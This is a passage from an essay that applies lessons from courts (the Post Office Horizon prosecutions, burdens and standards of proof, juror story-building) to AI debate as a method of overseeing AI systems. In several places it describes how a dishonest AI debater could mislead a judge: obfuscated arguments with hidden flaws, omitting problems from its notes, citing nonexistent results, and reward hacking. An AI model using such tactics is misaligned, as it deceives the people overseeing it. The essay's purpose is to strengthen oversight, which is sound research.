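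The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980). American television makers had accused Japanese competitors of a conspiracy lasting about thirty years, and the parties had already produced millions of documents. The court decided that a jury trial would be unfair if the jurors could not reach a rational decision with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law. It told trial judges to consider the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts and how easily a jury could consider its parts separately. The case ended without a trial, so no one found out whether a jury could have understood it.

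In a 1994 study of trial complexity, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod questioned the judges, lawyers and jurors in 160 real trials in 33 American states, and compared each jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. Judges disagreed with juries about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. This is evidence against the idea that complexity confuses juries more than judges. It doesn't show that either was right, since both could make the same mistake.

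In England, the Jubilee Line fraud trial became the standard example used to argue against juries in such cases. Prosecutors accused several men of corruption and fraud over contracts to extend a London Underground line. The trial opened in 2003 and collapsed in March 2005, after illness, legal argument and the loss of jurors had repeatedly interrupted it. Newspapers put the cost at about £60 million. When the psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors for the official review, they said they had followed the evidence, and they complained more about the delays and the damage to their working lives.

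The jurors' account counts against the popular explanation of the collapse, but it doesn't test how well they understood the evidence. They never reached a verdict, and people who misunderstand evidence don't always know it.

In a 1996 experiment, Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested what jurors do when evidence is hard to understand. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. The researchers varied the expert witness's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Jurors found the expert with better credentials more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but credentials made no difference when it was simple.

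A confused fact-finder still reaches a verdict, but bases it on something other than the argument, such as an expert's credentials. An AI debater has no academic credentials, but it can write in the style of someone who does. A language model acting as judge may also rely on cues that would not occur to a lawyer, such as the order in which it reads the arguments.

England may soon remove juries from some of these trials. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster as Justice Secretary sets out* (2026), the government has dropped a wider plan for judges to try criminal cases alone, but has kept it for long, technical fraud and financial cases. The government cites the personal and financial burden of trials that last for months, which is close to what the Jubilee Line jurors complained about. It doesn't claim that jurors fail to understand the evidence.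 JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that opposes restricting jury trials, notes that an independent review by Sir Brian Leveson also recommended judge-only trials for complex fraud. The bill reached its committee stage in the House of Lords in November 2026.

### The Post Office prosecutions

The closest legal parallel to an obfuscated argument comes from much smaller trials, those of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices in Britain. From 1999, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions.

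Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should hold £42,000, but the sub-postmaster counts only £40,000. Somebody may have stolen £2,000, a clerk may have typed a wrong figure, or the software may have recorded a payment twice. An innocent sub-postmaster knows that an accusation of theft is false, but doesn't know what caused the shortfall. If one of 5,000 transactions is wrong, checking 200 at random will find it only 4 percent of the time. The sub-postmaster also needs a separate, reliable record to check them against.

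In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She had admitted false accounting, because she had signed accounts she knew didn't balance, but denied theft. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon but did not get everything their expert wanted. He could only suggest faults that might have caused the losses.

The prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was a robust system and that Misra would have been aware of any real computer problem. This argument treats a failure to find a fault as evidence that no fault exists, the same inference that lets an obfuscated argument succeed. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

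That year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a fault that users could not have noticed. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists it first, as the "receipts and payments mismatch". If a sub-postmaster cancelled at a certain point while closing the accounts, the branch's own figures appeared to balance, but a discrepancy remained in the central records. Notes from a meeting about the bug recorded that the branch would receive no warning, and that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures.

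That bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it can't explain her losses. But it shows that the prosecutor's assumption was unsafe, and the jury didn't hear about the bug.

A judge without a jury had already made a similar mistake. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer at his trial, lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge concluded that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects." Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. This made the hidden fault harder to expose, because other sub-postmasters could see how much they might have to pay if they disputed Horizon's figures and lost.

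The law also helped the Post Office. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have such evidence. Computer Weekly reports that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required proof that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, just as Horizon was coming into use.

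### What the error records changed

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 sub-postmasters sued together, which gave them the money and the standing to demand records that none of them had obtained alone. Fujitsu kept more than 200,000 records of individual incidents and a Known Error Log, which described faults and how support staff should handle them. The Post Office at first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and outside the Post Office's control.

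Once the sub-postmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, could search these records, he could look for faults that engineers had already described and then check which branches they had affected, instead of guessing what might have gone wrong in a single branch. The records also helped to establish that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

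On 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The sub-postmasters' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual evidence. Misra's expert could hardly have provided such evidence without the error records.

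In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others without identifying the bug behind each shortfall. The court reasoned that these prosecutions had depended on Horizon's figures, and that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate or disclose serious questions about the system's reliability. It rejected three other appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

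AI debate could use a similar test. A judge who can't find the mistake in a long argument could ask how often arguments made in the same way have reached the right answer on questions whose answers people can check. A poor record would justify rejecting the argument even if the honest debater couldn't point to a bad step. A good record would be less informative if the new question were much harder than the old ones.

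Horizon differs from a true obfuscated argument in an important way, because Fujitsu's engineers had located many of Horizon's flaws. The system seemed unsearchable to the sub-postmasters, but part of their problem was that they lacked information that a court could order disclosed. No such order would have helped the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example, because the dishonest debater didn't know the factors either.

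### The computer-evidence presumption in 2026

The UK government has not yet abolished the presumption. Its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause in the House of Lords that would have removed the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the clause, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

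Another supporter, Baroness Kidron, asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. She acknowledged the minister's concern about how common computers are. Almost any prosecution may now include phone records, bank records or camera footage, and proving separately that each device worked could cause long delays.

Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, answered this concern with examples from France and Germany. According to a letter to him from the minister, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German law requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. He observed that the criminal courts had not come to a standstill in either country.

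Chakrabarti withdrew the clause because she expected the government to act through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Arbuthnot accepted that this might be the right route but complained that it would leave the presumption in place (Hansard). The bill became law without her clause on 8 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

Researchers at Probable Futures have proposed a larger change that would require prosecutors and software developers to show that a system is reliable. This would put the work on those with the best access to the system. Courts would also have to decide what counts as adequate testing, since no test can prove that a large program has no bugs.

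### Which remedies would work in AI debate

Courts have developed several remedies for complexity, and each works better against some of its effects than others.

Disclosure was the most important remedy in *Bates*. English prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence. Developers could apply a similar rule to AI debaters by giving each one the other's working notes, search results and abandoned arguments. This would be especially useful to a critic who would otherwise see only a finished answer. If a debater had calculated something twice and got two different results, the critic could show the judge both.

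Training could weaken this remedy. If a debater loses whenever its notes reveal a problem, training rewards it for leaving problems out of its notes. Developers would need records that the debater can't edit, such as a log of every program it ran. Horizon's error records were useful partly because engineers wrote them to fix faults and didn't expect the other side to read them in court.

Disclosure can also give the recipient too much to read. The Post Office's opponents needed experts to search the incident records, and modern fraud investigations may involve far more material. Jarvis (2026), in *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences*, describes the government's response to 45 recommendations from the barrister Jonathan Fisher's review of the disclosure rules. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports that new AI tools could ease investigators'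 disclosure burdens in economic crime cases, but will probably also change what investigators and defence lawyers dispute. AI debaters can read a large file much faster than a law firm can, so excessive disclosure should be less of a problem for them, as long as the judge doesn't have to read it too.

Proportionality rules address expense more directly. Since 2015, the main American discovery rule has required courts to weigh the burden of a request against its likely benefit, and to consider the amount at stake and each side's resources and access to the information. A limit on computing power would do something similar in AI debate, but it could also prevent the honest debater from finding a hidden flaw. Suppose a false argument has a million steps, one of them wrong, and each debater can check only 10,000. The honest debater, checking steps at random, would find the mistake 1 percent of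 the time.

Horizon illustrates the same danger. If one sub-postmaster with a £2,000 shortfall had asked to search more than 200,000 incident records, a judge might reasonably have called the request disproportionate. The search made sense only because the same records bore on hundreds of cases. Developers who use debate for training face a similar choice. A search that takes too much work to justify for one answer may be worthwhile if it reveals a type of mistake that the model would otherwise repeat thousands of times.

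Length limits help a judge who would struggle to follow a long argument. In federal appeals, each side's main brief is normally limited to 13,000 words. Debate experiments already impose much tighter limits, and these do little against hidden flaws. The case against Misra was easy to state: the computer showed that money was missing, and the computer worked. All the complexity was in the computer system that the second claim was about.

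A limit would help against hidden flaws only if it covered the whole argument, including every step the debater has not yet written out, as it does in doubly-efficient debate.

American federal judges can also appoint an independent expert, but they seldom do. In a survey Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published in 1993, only about one judge in five had ever appointed one. An expert who works for neither side could help a jury that would otherwise rely on credentials, although the jury might then defer to the expert because of that neutrality.

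The Post Office tried something similar outside the courts in 2012, when it hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to examine sub-postmasters' complaints. Its 2013 interim report described defects that had affected 76 branches, but the investigators struggled to get the documents they wanted, and the Post Office ended their appointment in 2015. An independent examiner in AI debate would need access to the debaters' records, and the debaters should not be able to dismiss it.

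An examiner would find RSA-2048 as hard to factor as the debaters do. But the examiner could measure the track record of a debater's method, which is probably more useful than reading the argument again when nobody can locate the flaw.

### Flaws that nobody counts

Horizon is a well-documented case of hidden flaws deciding trials, but we can't tell from court records how often this happens. Suppose two court systems each decide 1,000 complex cases, of which ten depend on a hidden flaw in the first system and 300 in the second. If lawyers eventually discover nine of these flaws in each system, both will have a record of nine known errors.

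Discovery may also come very late. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the problem. Campaigners and former users had to reconstruct how it worked. Lord Beamish thought there were fewer than 30 Capture cases, and the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal after the convicted woman had died. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that the Post Office was still objecting, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

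The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Lawyers exposed Horizon's faults because engineers had written them down and enough victims joined together to pay for a search. Without those records, the sub-postmasters might still have been unable to explain their losses. Flaws that come to light in court are therefore likely to be ones that somebody could locate, and so the least like the flaws in obfuscated arguments. This also means that a shortage of known examples is poor evidence that hard-to-locate flaws are rare.

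Debate researchers can avoid part of this problem by using questions with known answers. Any argument for a wrong answer must contain a flaw, even if the researchers can't find it, so they can count how often honest debaters fail to identify one and how often judges accept the argument as a result. Both failures may be more common on the questions that scalable oversight is meant to address, because questions with known answers tend to be ones whose arguments people can check.

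## Burdens and standards of proof as rules for judging debates

Courts that convicted sub-postmasters on Horizon's figures relied partly on a presumption that computers work properly. A presumption tells a court what to decide when the evidence leaves it unsure. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge cannot answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), however hard the case. They warn that an AI system that decided cases on weak evidence without applying the burden of proof would skip a fundamental part of fair procedure.

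*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) discusses the scholar Gaskins, who held that a burden of proof serves to compensate for uncertainty. In the paper's example, an injured person sues someone for negligence, and the judge tells the jury that the injured person bears the risk of failing to persuade them about the cause. If the jurors can't tell what caused the injury, the injured person loses, even though the other side has proved nothing.

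### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to avoid losing by default. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the decider is still unsure after hearing everything.

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) gives the example of a woman who shot and killed a robber in her house. She has the burden of production on self-defence, so if nobody offers evidence of it, the court ignores the possibility. Once she offers some, the prosecution has to persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. If the court can't decide whether the robber was threatening her or running away, it must acquit her.

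They contrast this with a law that makes doctors liable for harming a patient unless they show they were not negligent. If the court can't decide whether a doctor followed the medical guidelines, the doctor loses. The courts are equally unsure in both cases, so only the burden of persuasion explains why the woman wins and the doctor loses.

The standard of proof sets how sure the decider must be. American civil cases normally require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim must be more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) notes that continental European countries and others with similar legal systems don't clearly separate the two standards.

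### Deriving a threshold from the cost of mistakes

*Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981) describes law professor John Kaplan's proposal to derive the standard from decision theory. Suppose the jury thinks the defendant is guilty with probability p. Convicting an innocent person has cost C, and acquitting a guilty one has cost A. If the jury convicts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it acquits, the expected cost is p × A. Convicting is therefore the better choice only when

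p > C / (C + A)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which matches the civil standard. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues report that scholars usually round this to 90 percent.

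The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false conviction to the harm from a false acquittal, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change it. Courts often justify the criminal standard by saying that the stakes are high, but Kaplow points out that high stakes make false acquittals worse too.

A 91 percent threshold also doesn't mean that ten guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted. If 1,000 defendants each have a 95 percent chance of being guilty, juries that follow the formula will convict them all, so about 50 innocent people will be convicted and no guilty people will go free.

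The formula suggests that the threshold in AI debate should depend on how the answer will be used. A person asking which novel to read next can act on an answer that is 55 percent likely to be right. Someone asking whether two drugs are safe to take together should require a much higher probability before accepting a "yes", and a much lower one before accepting a "no".

### Whether jurors apply the standards

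Courts state these standards in words, and people understand the words differently. Dhami and colleagues report that some judges and jurors put the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt at around 90 percent or higher, while other studies found much lower figures. One of these, Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's *Concept in Search of a Definition* (1996), gave each of 80 six-person juries one of five explanations of reasonable doubt. Participants in Berg's *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation* set the criminal threshold at 92 to 94 percent, close to the formula's answer. But they set the civil threshold at 80 percent, at which many plaintiffs with the better case would lose.

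In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether numbers would help jurors apply standards of proof. They gave mock jurors definitions of three standards, from least to most strict: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. When the definitions were given as probabilities, fewer jurors found for the plaintiff as the standard became stricter, as the law intends. The usual legal wording did not have this effect, even with numbers added. However, Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that definitions combining legal wording and numbers did work as intended.

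In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) gave 67 law students a mock civil case in which statistics put the chance of liability at 70, 51 or 50.01 percent. Describing the civil standard of proof as 51 percent did not get them to assign liability correctly.

The students may have had reason to hesitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a family of puzzles in which guilt or liability is highly probable but a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong. In the gatecrasher paradox, one of the difficulties surveyed in Stefaniak and Urbaniak's *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (2018), most of the people at an event got in without paying. If 501 of 1,000 spectators did so, the organisers could sue each spectator in turn, prove a 50.1 percent chance of liability every time, and collect from everyone,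 including the 499 who bought tickets.

A debate judge who knows that an expert is right 88 percent of the time is in a similar position. Every answer the expert gives passes a 50 percent threshold before the debate starts, even though the judge has learned nothing about whether that particular answer is wrong.

Software could at least apply a numerical threshold consistently. An AI judge would output a probability, and a program would compare it with the number the developers had chosen, so nobody would have to interpret "reasonable doubt". The judge's probabilities would still have to be accurate.

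### Thresholds that change behaviour

The cost formula takes the cases as given, but Kaplow objects that courts exist largely to influence what people do before any case begins. Under a lower threshold, wrongdoers are more likely to be found liable, so fewer people commit harmful acts. A lower threshold also discourages harmless acts, which lawyers call chilling. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken verdict may turn away risky patients. The best threshold therefore depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the threshold would prevent, and on how much good or harm those acts do. Kaplow finds almost no overlap between these factors and the ones that determine whether a defendant is more likely liable than not.

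This can cause a stricter standard of proof to increase the number of wrongful penalties. Suppose 1,000 firms engage in a harmless practice and courts wrongly penalise 5 percent of them, or 50 firms. A stricter standard cuts the rate to 3 percent, but the practice now looks safer, so the number of firms engaging in it rises to 2,000. Courts then wrongly penalise 60 firms.

Kaplow also shows why a court's error rate can be a poor guide. Suppose police ticket parked cars at random, and a court upholds half the tickets by flipping a coin. Paying the meter doesn't protect drivers from a ticket, so nobody pays. Every ticketed driver is therefore guilty, and the court never penalises an innocent one.

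The same could happen in training. If a judge rejects answers at random, training doesn't reward a model for being right. Once the model gives mostly wrong answers, nearly every rejection is correct, and a developer who counted only wrongful rejections would think the judge was excellent. Developers need to check what the model has learned to say as well as how often the judge is right.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately, such as whether to approve a drug. These resemble medical decisions, where a doctor weighs the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, discusses proposals to use decision theory for preventive criminal sanctions, which also concern future conduct. Deciding whether to act on an AI system's answer is this kind of decision, so the simple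 formula fits it fairly well.

A verdict used for training also affects the model's later answers, so one debate may need two thresholds, one for accepting an answer and one for rewarding it. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure that an answer is right, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. A user should accept the answer. A developer might still withhold the reward if the model could easily have given better evidence for a true answer, because a strict rule would then discourage false answers but few true ones. If the model could not have given better evidence, the strict rule would teach it to avoid hard questions.

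### The rules that debate researchers have used

In the 2018 proposal, a debater caught in a lie loses. This rule gives perfect debaters a strong reason never to lie, but Michael and colleagues dropped it because an honest debater might misread the story and a judge might not be able to tell whether a statement was false. Michael and colleagues asked judges only to decide which answer was correct. Judges still usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

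Whether an automatic loss for a false statement makes sense depends on how often judges catch each debater. Suppose that in 100 debates, judges catch only the dishonest debater in a false statement 40 times and only the honest debater 4 times. An automatic loss is then correct in 40 of 44 cases, or 91 percent. If judges instead catch only the honest debater 20 times, it is correct in 40 of 60, or 67 percent. In the New York University experiment, an exposed falsehood by the honest debater contributed to 8 percent of the wrong verdicts in human debates. At least one honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

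Michael and colleagues' logarithmic scoring rule gives judges their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 70 percent sure has an expected score of −0.88 for reporting 70 percent, −1.10 for reporting 90 and −1 for reporting 50. The debaters' scores were also logarithmic, so raising the judge's probability from 10 to 20 percent improved a debater's score as much as raising it from 40 to 80. If only the verdict had counted, the increase from 10 to 20 percent would not have improved the debater's score.

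When a judge reports a probability, the person using the answer still needs a threshold for accepting it, but can choose what that threshold is. This only works if the probabilities match how often the judge is right. When judges of human debates were at least 95 percent confident, they were right 88 percent of the time. Someone who applied Blackstone's 91 percent threshold would accept those verdicts even though their accuracy was below it. Below 90 percent confidence, the same judges tended to be too cautious.

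For debates too confusing to decide, Michael and colleagues suggest a fallback in which a side wins only if it gives positive proof of its position. The judge could then no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it. In the prime-counting debate, that inference allowed the judge to trust a total without checking every number. Requiring positive proof pushes debate back towards questions a single advocate can settle, such as whether a seating plan exists. It also leaves some debates with no winner, which a court could not allow.

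Google DeepMind's researchers gave their judge more specific instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One model plays both debaters, solving a mathematics problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. A weaker model decides whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice may rely on standard undergraduate facts, but if she cites an advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without a complete proof, the judge must count her solution as incorrect. The researchers also warn the judge that Alice may cite results that don't exist.

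This is a burden of production, because Alice has to prove the theorem and Bob doesn't have to disprove it. The rule protects a weak judge from the kind of invented authority that the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted. But under the judge's other instructions, the verdict depends solely on whether the answer is right, and a correct answer can rest on a real theorem that Alice has no room to prove. The judge also has discretion over what counts as advanced, so Alice can't be sure beforehand what she has to prove.

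In one version of Bob's instructions, if he finds no mistake, he must not suggest that the solution is correct, because he may have missed something. Instead, he should point the judge to the part that most needs checking. That makes it harder for the judge to treat the lack of a specific objection as proof that the solution is correct. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also allowed draws, but the results were no better than training without a critic.

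### When every step is probably right

Suppose a patient must prove that a doctor was careless and that the treatment caused an injury. The jury thinks each is 70 percent likely. Each passes the civil standard, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The patient has proved every element of a claim that is probably false, which lawyers call the conjunction paradox. If the elements are related, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent.

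Long arguments make the problem worse, as in the physics debates. If an argument has 30 independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 74 percent. That is enough for a civil verdict but well short of 91 percent. With steps this reliable, the chance that the whole argument is right falls below 91 percent at the tenth step and below 50 percent at the 69th.

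Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, replies that the civil standard should compare probabilities instead of setting an absolute threshold of 0.5. The patient's account has a 49 percent chance of being true. The doctor's possible accounts are that the treatment was careless but did no harm (21 percent), was careful but caused the injury (21 percent), or was careful and did no harm (9 percent). The patient's account is more than twice as likely as any one of these.

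In *Death of paradox*, Clermont replaces ordinary probability with fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth. A combined claim is then as strong as its weakest part, so a case with two elements at 70 percent is also at 70 percent.

The table applies both replies to longer arguments, treating a rival account as one that names exactly which steps are wrong.

| Argument | Chance that every step is right | Cheng: odds against the likeliest rival | Clermont: strength of the weakest step |
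|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps at 70% | 49% | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 30 steps at 99% | 74% | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 100 steps at 99% | 37% | 99 to 1 | 99% |

Neither reply would help a judge faced with an obfuscated argument. The hundred-step argument probably contains a mistake, yet it scores as well as the thirty-step one on both measures. Cheng's comparison works in court because a defendant often knows what happened and can fairly be expected to give a specific account. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can say only that some step is wrong. In the last row, that claim has a 63 percent chance of being true, but no specific version of it has more than a 0.4 percent chance.

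Other scholars think fact-finders should ask which side's explanation accounts better for the evidence as a whole. Michael Pardo, who wrote *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2026), defends this view. It suits a debate about a story, where each side offers a reading and the judge can ask which fits the quotations better. It gives little help to a critic whose only explanation is "there is a mistake somewhere". And if both debaters are wrong, the judge can only choose between wrong explanations.

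Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps, which causes the paradox in court, may be more useful to a debate judge. This penalizes long arguments, so Bob's two-step proof that RSA-2048 is composite would easily beat Alice's million claims about its factors. But it also penalizes honest experts whose arguments need a hundred steps, and it assumes the steps are independent. If every step relies on the same textbook, they may all be right or all be wrong.

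### Who should carry the burden

Nutter's *On Reconsideration* uses the story of King Solomon and the two women who each claimed to be the mother of the same baby. Giving either woman the burden of proof would have been unfair, because neither speaking first nor happening to hold the baby is a reason to have to prove more. Two AI debaters who have the same text and were randomly assigned sides are in much the same position, so splitting the burden evenly is a sensible starting point.

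In proposer-critic debate, the two sides have different roles. Bruce Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* analyses who should carry the burden if the aim is to keep down the total cost of handling disputes and deciding them wrongly. On that approach, a proposer who has already done the working and can easily show it is the natural choice to carry the burden.

Sobel (1985), in *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes*, explains how the choice can shape what the parties do. Two people want the same thing, and a judge wants to give it to the one with the stronger claim. Each knows how strong their own claim is and can pay to prove it, but neither can fake proof. If the judge takes the first person's silence as a sign of a weak claim, that person must pay for proof whenever their claim is strong, while the second can often save the money and still win. The judge's assumption then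 turns out to be correct, but it would have been equally correct if the judge had made it about the second person instead. In other outcomes, either person has some chance of winning without proof.

With a burden of proof, everyone knows which of these patterns to expect. Sobel compared how well different rules served the parties and society, and found the results ambiguous, so his model doesn't support a general rule that either the proposer or the critic should always carry the burden. It also doesn't cover debaters who can lie.

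### Moving the harm of an obfuscated argument

Suppose a judge hears 100 debates about arguments that are too long for anyone to check. In 80, the proposer's conclusion is true, and in 20 it is false and the argument is obfuscated. In every debate, the critic objects that there must be a mistake somewhere, and nothing in the debates helps the judge tell the two kinds apart.

If the critic has the burden of persuasion, the judge accepts all 100 conclusions, including the 20 false ones. If the proposer has it, the judge rejects them all, including the 80 true ones. Shifting the burden to the proposer protects people who would have relied on the false conclusions but harms people who needed the true ones.

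The judge can use the threshold formula to decide which kind of mistake to prefer, but not to learn more about any single argument. If both kinds are equally bad, accepting everything is better, because it leads to 20 mistakes while rejecting everything leads to 80. If accepting a false answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, accepting everything does 200 units of harm and rejecting everything does 80. The judge should then reject, since an answer's 80 percent chance of being right is below the 91 percent threshold.

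Reporting 80 percent every time would be accurate, but it would leave the user with the same choice. It would also give honest and dishonest proposers the same reward, so training could not favour honesty.

A demanding burden of proof can make it very hard to win with a long argument. In Calegari and Sartor's model, an argument that carries the burden of persuasion fails if any of its steps stays in doubt, so a critic can defeat a hundred-step argument by keeping one step unresolved. Li and colleagues' rule against fragile arguments also puts the burden on the proposer, who has to find an argument that would survive some mistakes.

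The 80 and 20 would change during training. If critics have the burden, proposers are rewarded for obfuscation and may learn to use it more often. If that raised false conclusions to 60 in 100, accepting everything would be the worse rule even if both kinds of error were equally harmful. If proposers have the burden, they get no reward for obfuscation, but they also get none for true conclusions that only a long argument can support, and the model may stop offering them. This is Kaplow's trade-off between deterrence and chilling, and the right balance depends on how quickly debaters adapt to each rule.

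It is also easier to correct the mistake of marking a true conclusion as unproved than the mistake of accepting a false one. When a conclusion is marked unproved, developers know which question remains open and can return to it with a better method or a stronger critic, whereas a false conclusion that the judge has accepted looks just like a true one.

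## Stories, rhetoric and prior beliefs in jury verdicts and debate judgments

In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors first turn the evidence into a story about what happened and then judge that story. Standards of proof rest on a different assumption, that jurors estimate how likely each part of a claim is.

### The story model

Trial evidence arrives out of order and with gaps. Jurors may hear about the end of a fight before they hear about a threat made the week before, and they may hear no testimony about what the defendant was thinking. According to Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors fill the gaps using what they know of similar events and their sense of what a complete story needs, such as a goal, an action and its consequences. When the judge explains the possible verdicts, jurors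 look for the one that best fits their story. For example, if they believe that a man was pinned against a wall, they must decide whether he was "unable to escape", as the law of self-defence may require.

Jurors grow more confident if their story explains the credible evidence, has no gaps or contradictions, and resembles things they know happen. A rival story that works equally well should make them less confident. Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference.

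Jurors can supply much of the story of a case themselves. Psychologists showed people called for jury duty a filmed murder trial and asked them to explain their verdicts. According to a summary by Alaska's Geophysical Institute, 45 percent of the events they mentioned had not come up in the trial. In a later study, people tended to "remember" evidence they had never heard if it fitted their verdict. Neither result shows that stories cause verdicts, because jurors might choose a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it.

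To settle this, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily jurors could build each side's story (*Explanation-Based Decision Making*, 1987; journal version 1988). They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence. Each side's statements followed either the order of events ("story order") or the order of testimony at the trial ("witness order"). The table shows the percentage of students who convicted.

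| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The same hundred statements produced a conviction rate of 31 percent in one order and 78 percent in another. Nobody knows which verdict was right, but the right verdict can't depend on the order of the statements. If the right verdict was guilty, 69 percent of the students were wrong in the order that favoured the defence, and if it was not guilty, 78 percent were wrong in the order that favoured the prosecution.

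Conviction rates were almost equal whether both sides used story order or neither did. Students were most confident when both sides used it. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it is somewhat at odds with their claim that a good rival story reduces confidence.

A lawyer depends on witnesses who each know part of what happened, whereas an AI debater can put its points in any order. So two equally able debaters should both be able to tell a story, which would cancel the advantage in the table. Equal ability wouldn't help, though, if the truth makes a worse story than the lie. An unidentified fault in a computer system lacks the person, motive and act that make a sub-postmaster taking money from the till a complete story. This may be part of the reason juries convicted on Horizon's figures.

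Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, thinks the story model is incomplete because jurors also weigh evidence analytically. But she worries that a familiar story can override well-founded doubts. Her example is the 2008 trial of Mark Jensen in Wisconsin. His wife, Julie, had died after swallowing a poison found in antifreeze. She had earlier given a neighbour a letter naming Mark as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said he had murdered her, and he said she had killed herself and framed him in revenge for an affair. The letter arguably fits both accounts, but jurors read it as part of the prosecution's, and one called it a "clear road map" to conviction.

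Jensen later won a new trial without the letter, and in 2023 a second jury also convicted him. The letter may therefore have mattered less than the first jurors thought. But the second conviction is only limited evidence that the first was correct, since two juries that hear much the same story can make the same mistake.

Lempert (1991), in *Telling Tales in Court*, suggests that story-building reinforces itself, because jurors give extra weight to evidence that fits the story they prefer and discount the rest. This bias resembles the premature diagnosis that Fuller feared, which a second presenter weakened in the first North Carolina experiment. Legal training may not prevent it. The four trial judges Hastie and Pennington observed also built stories, although they spent more time than jurors on credibility and the strength of inferences.

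### Manipulative styles in detective debates

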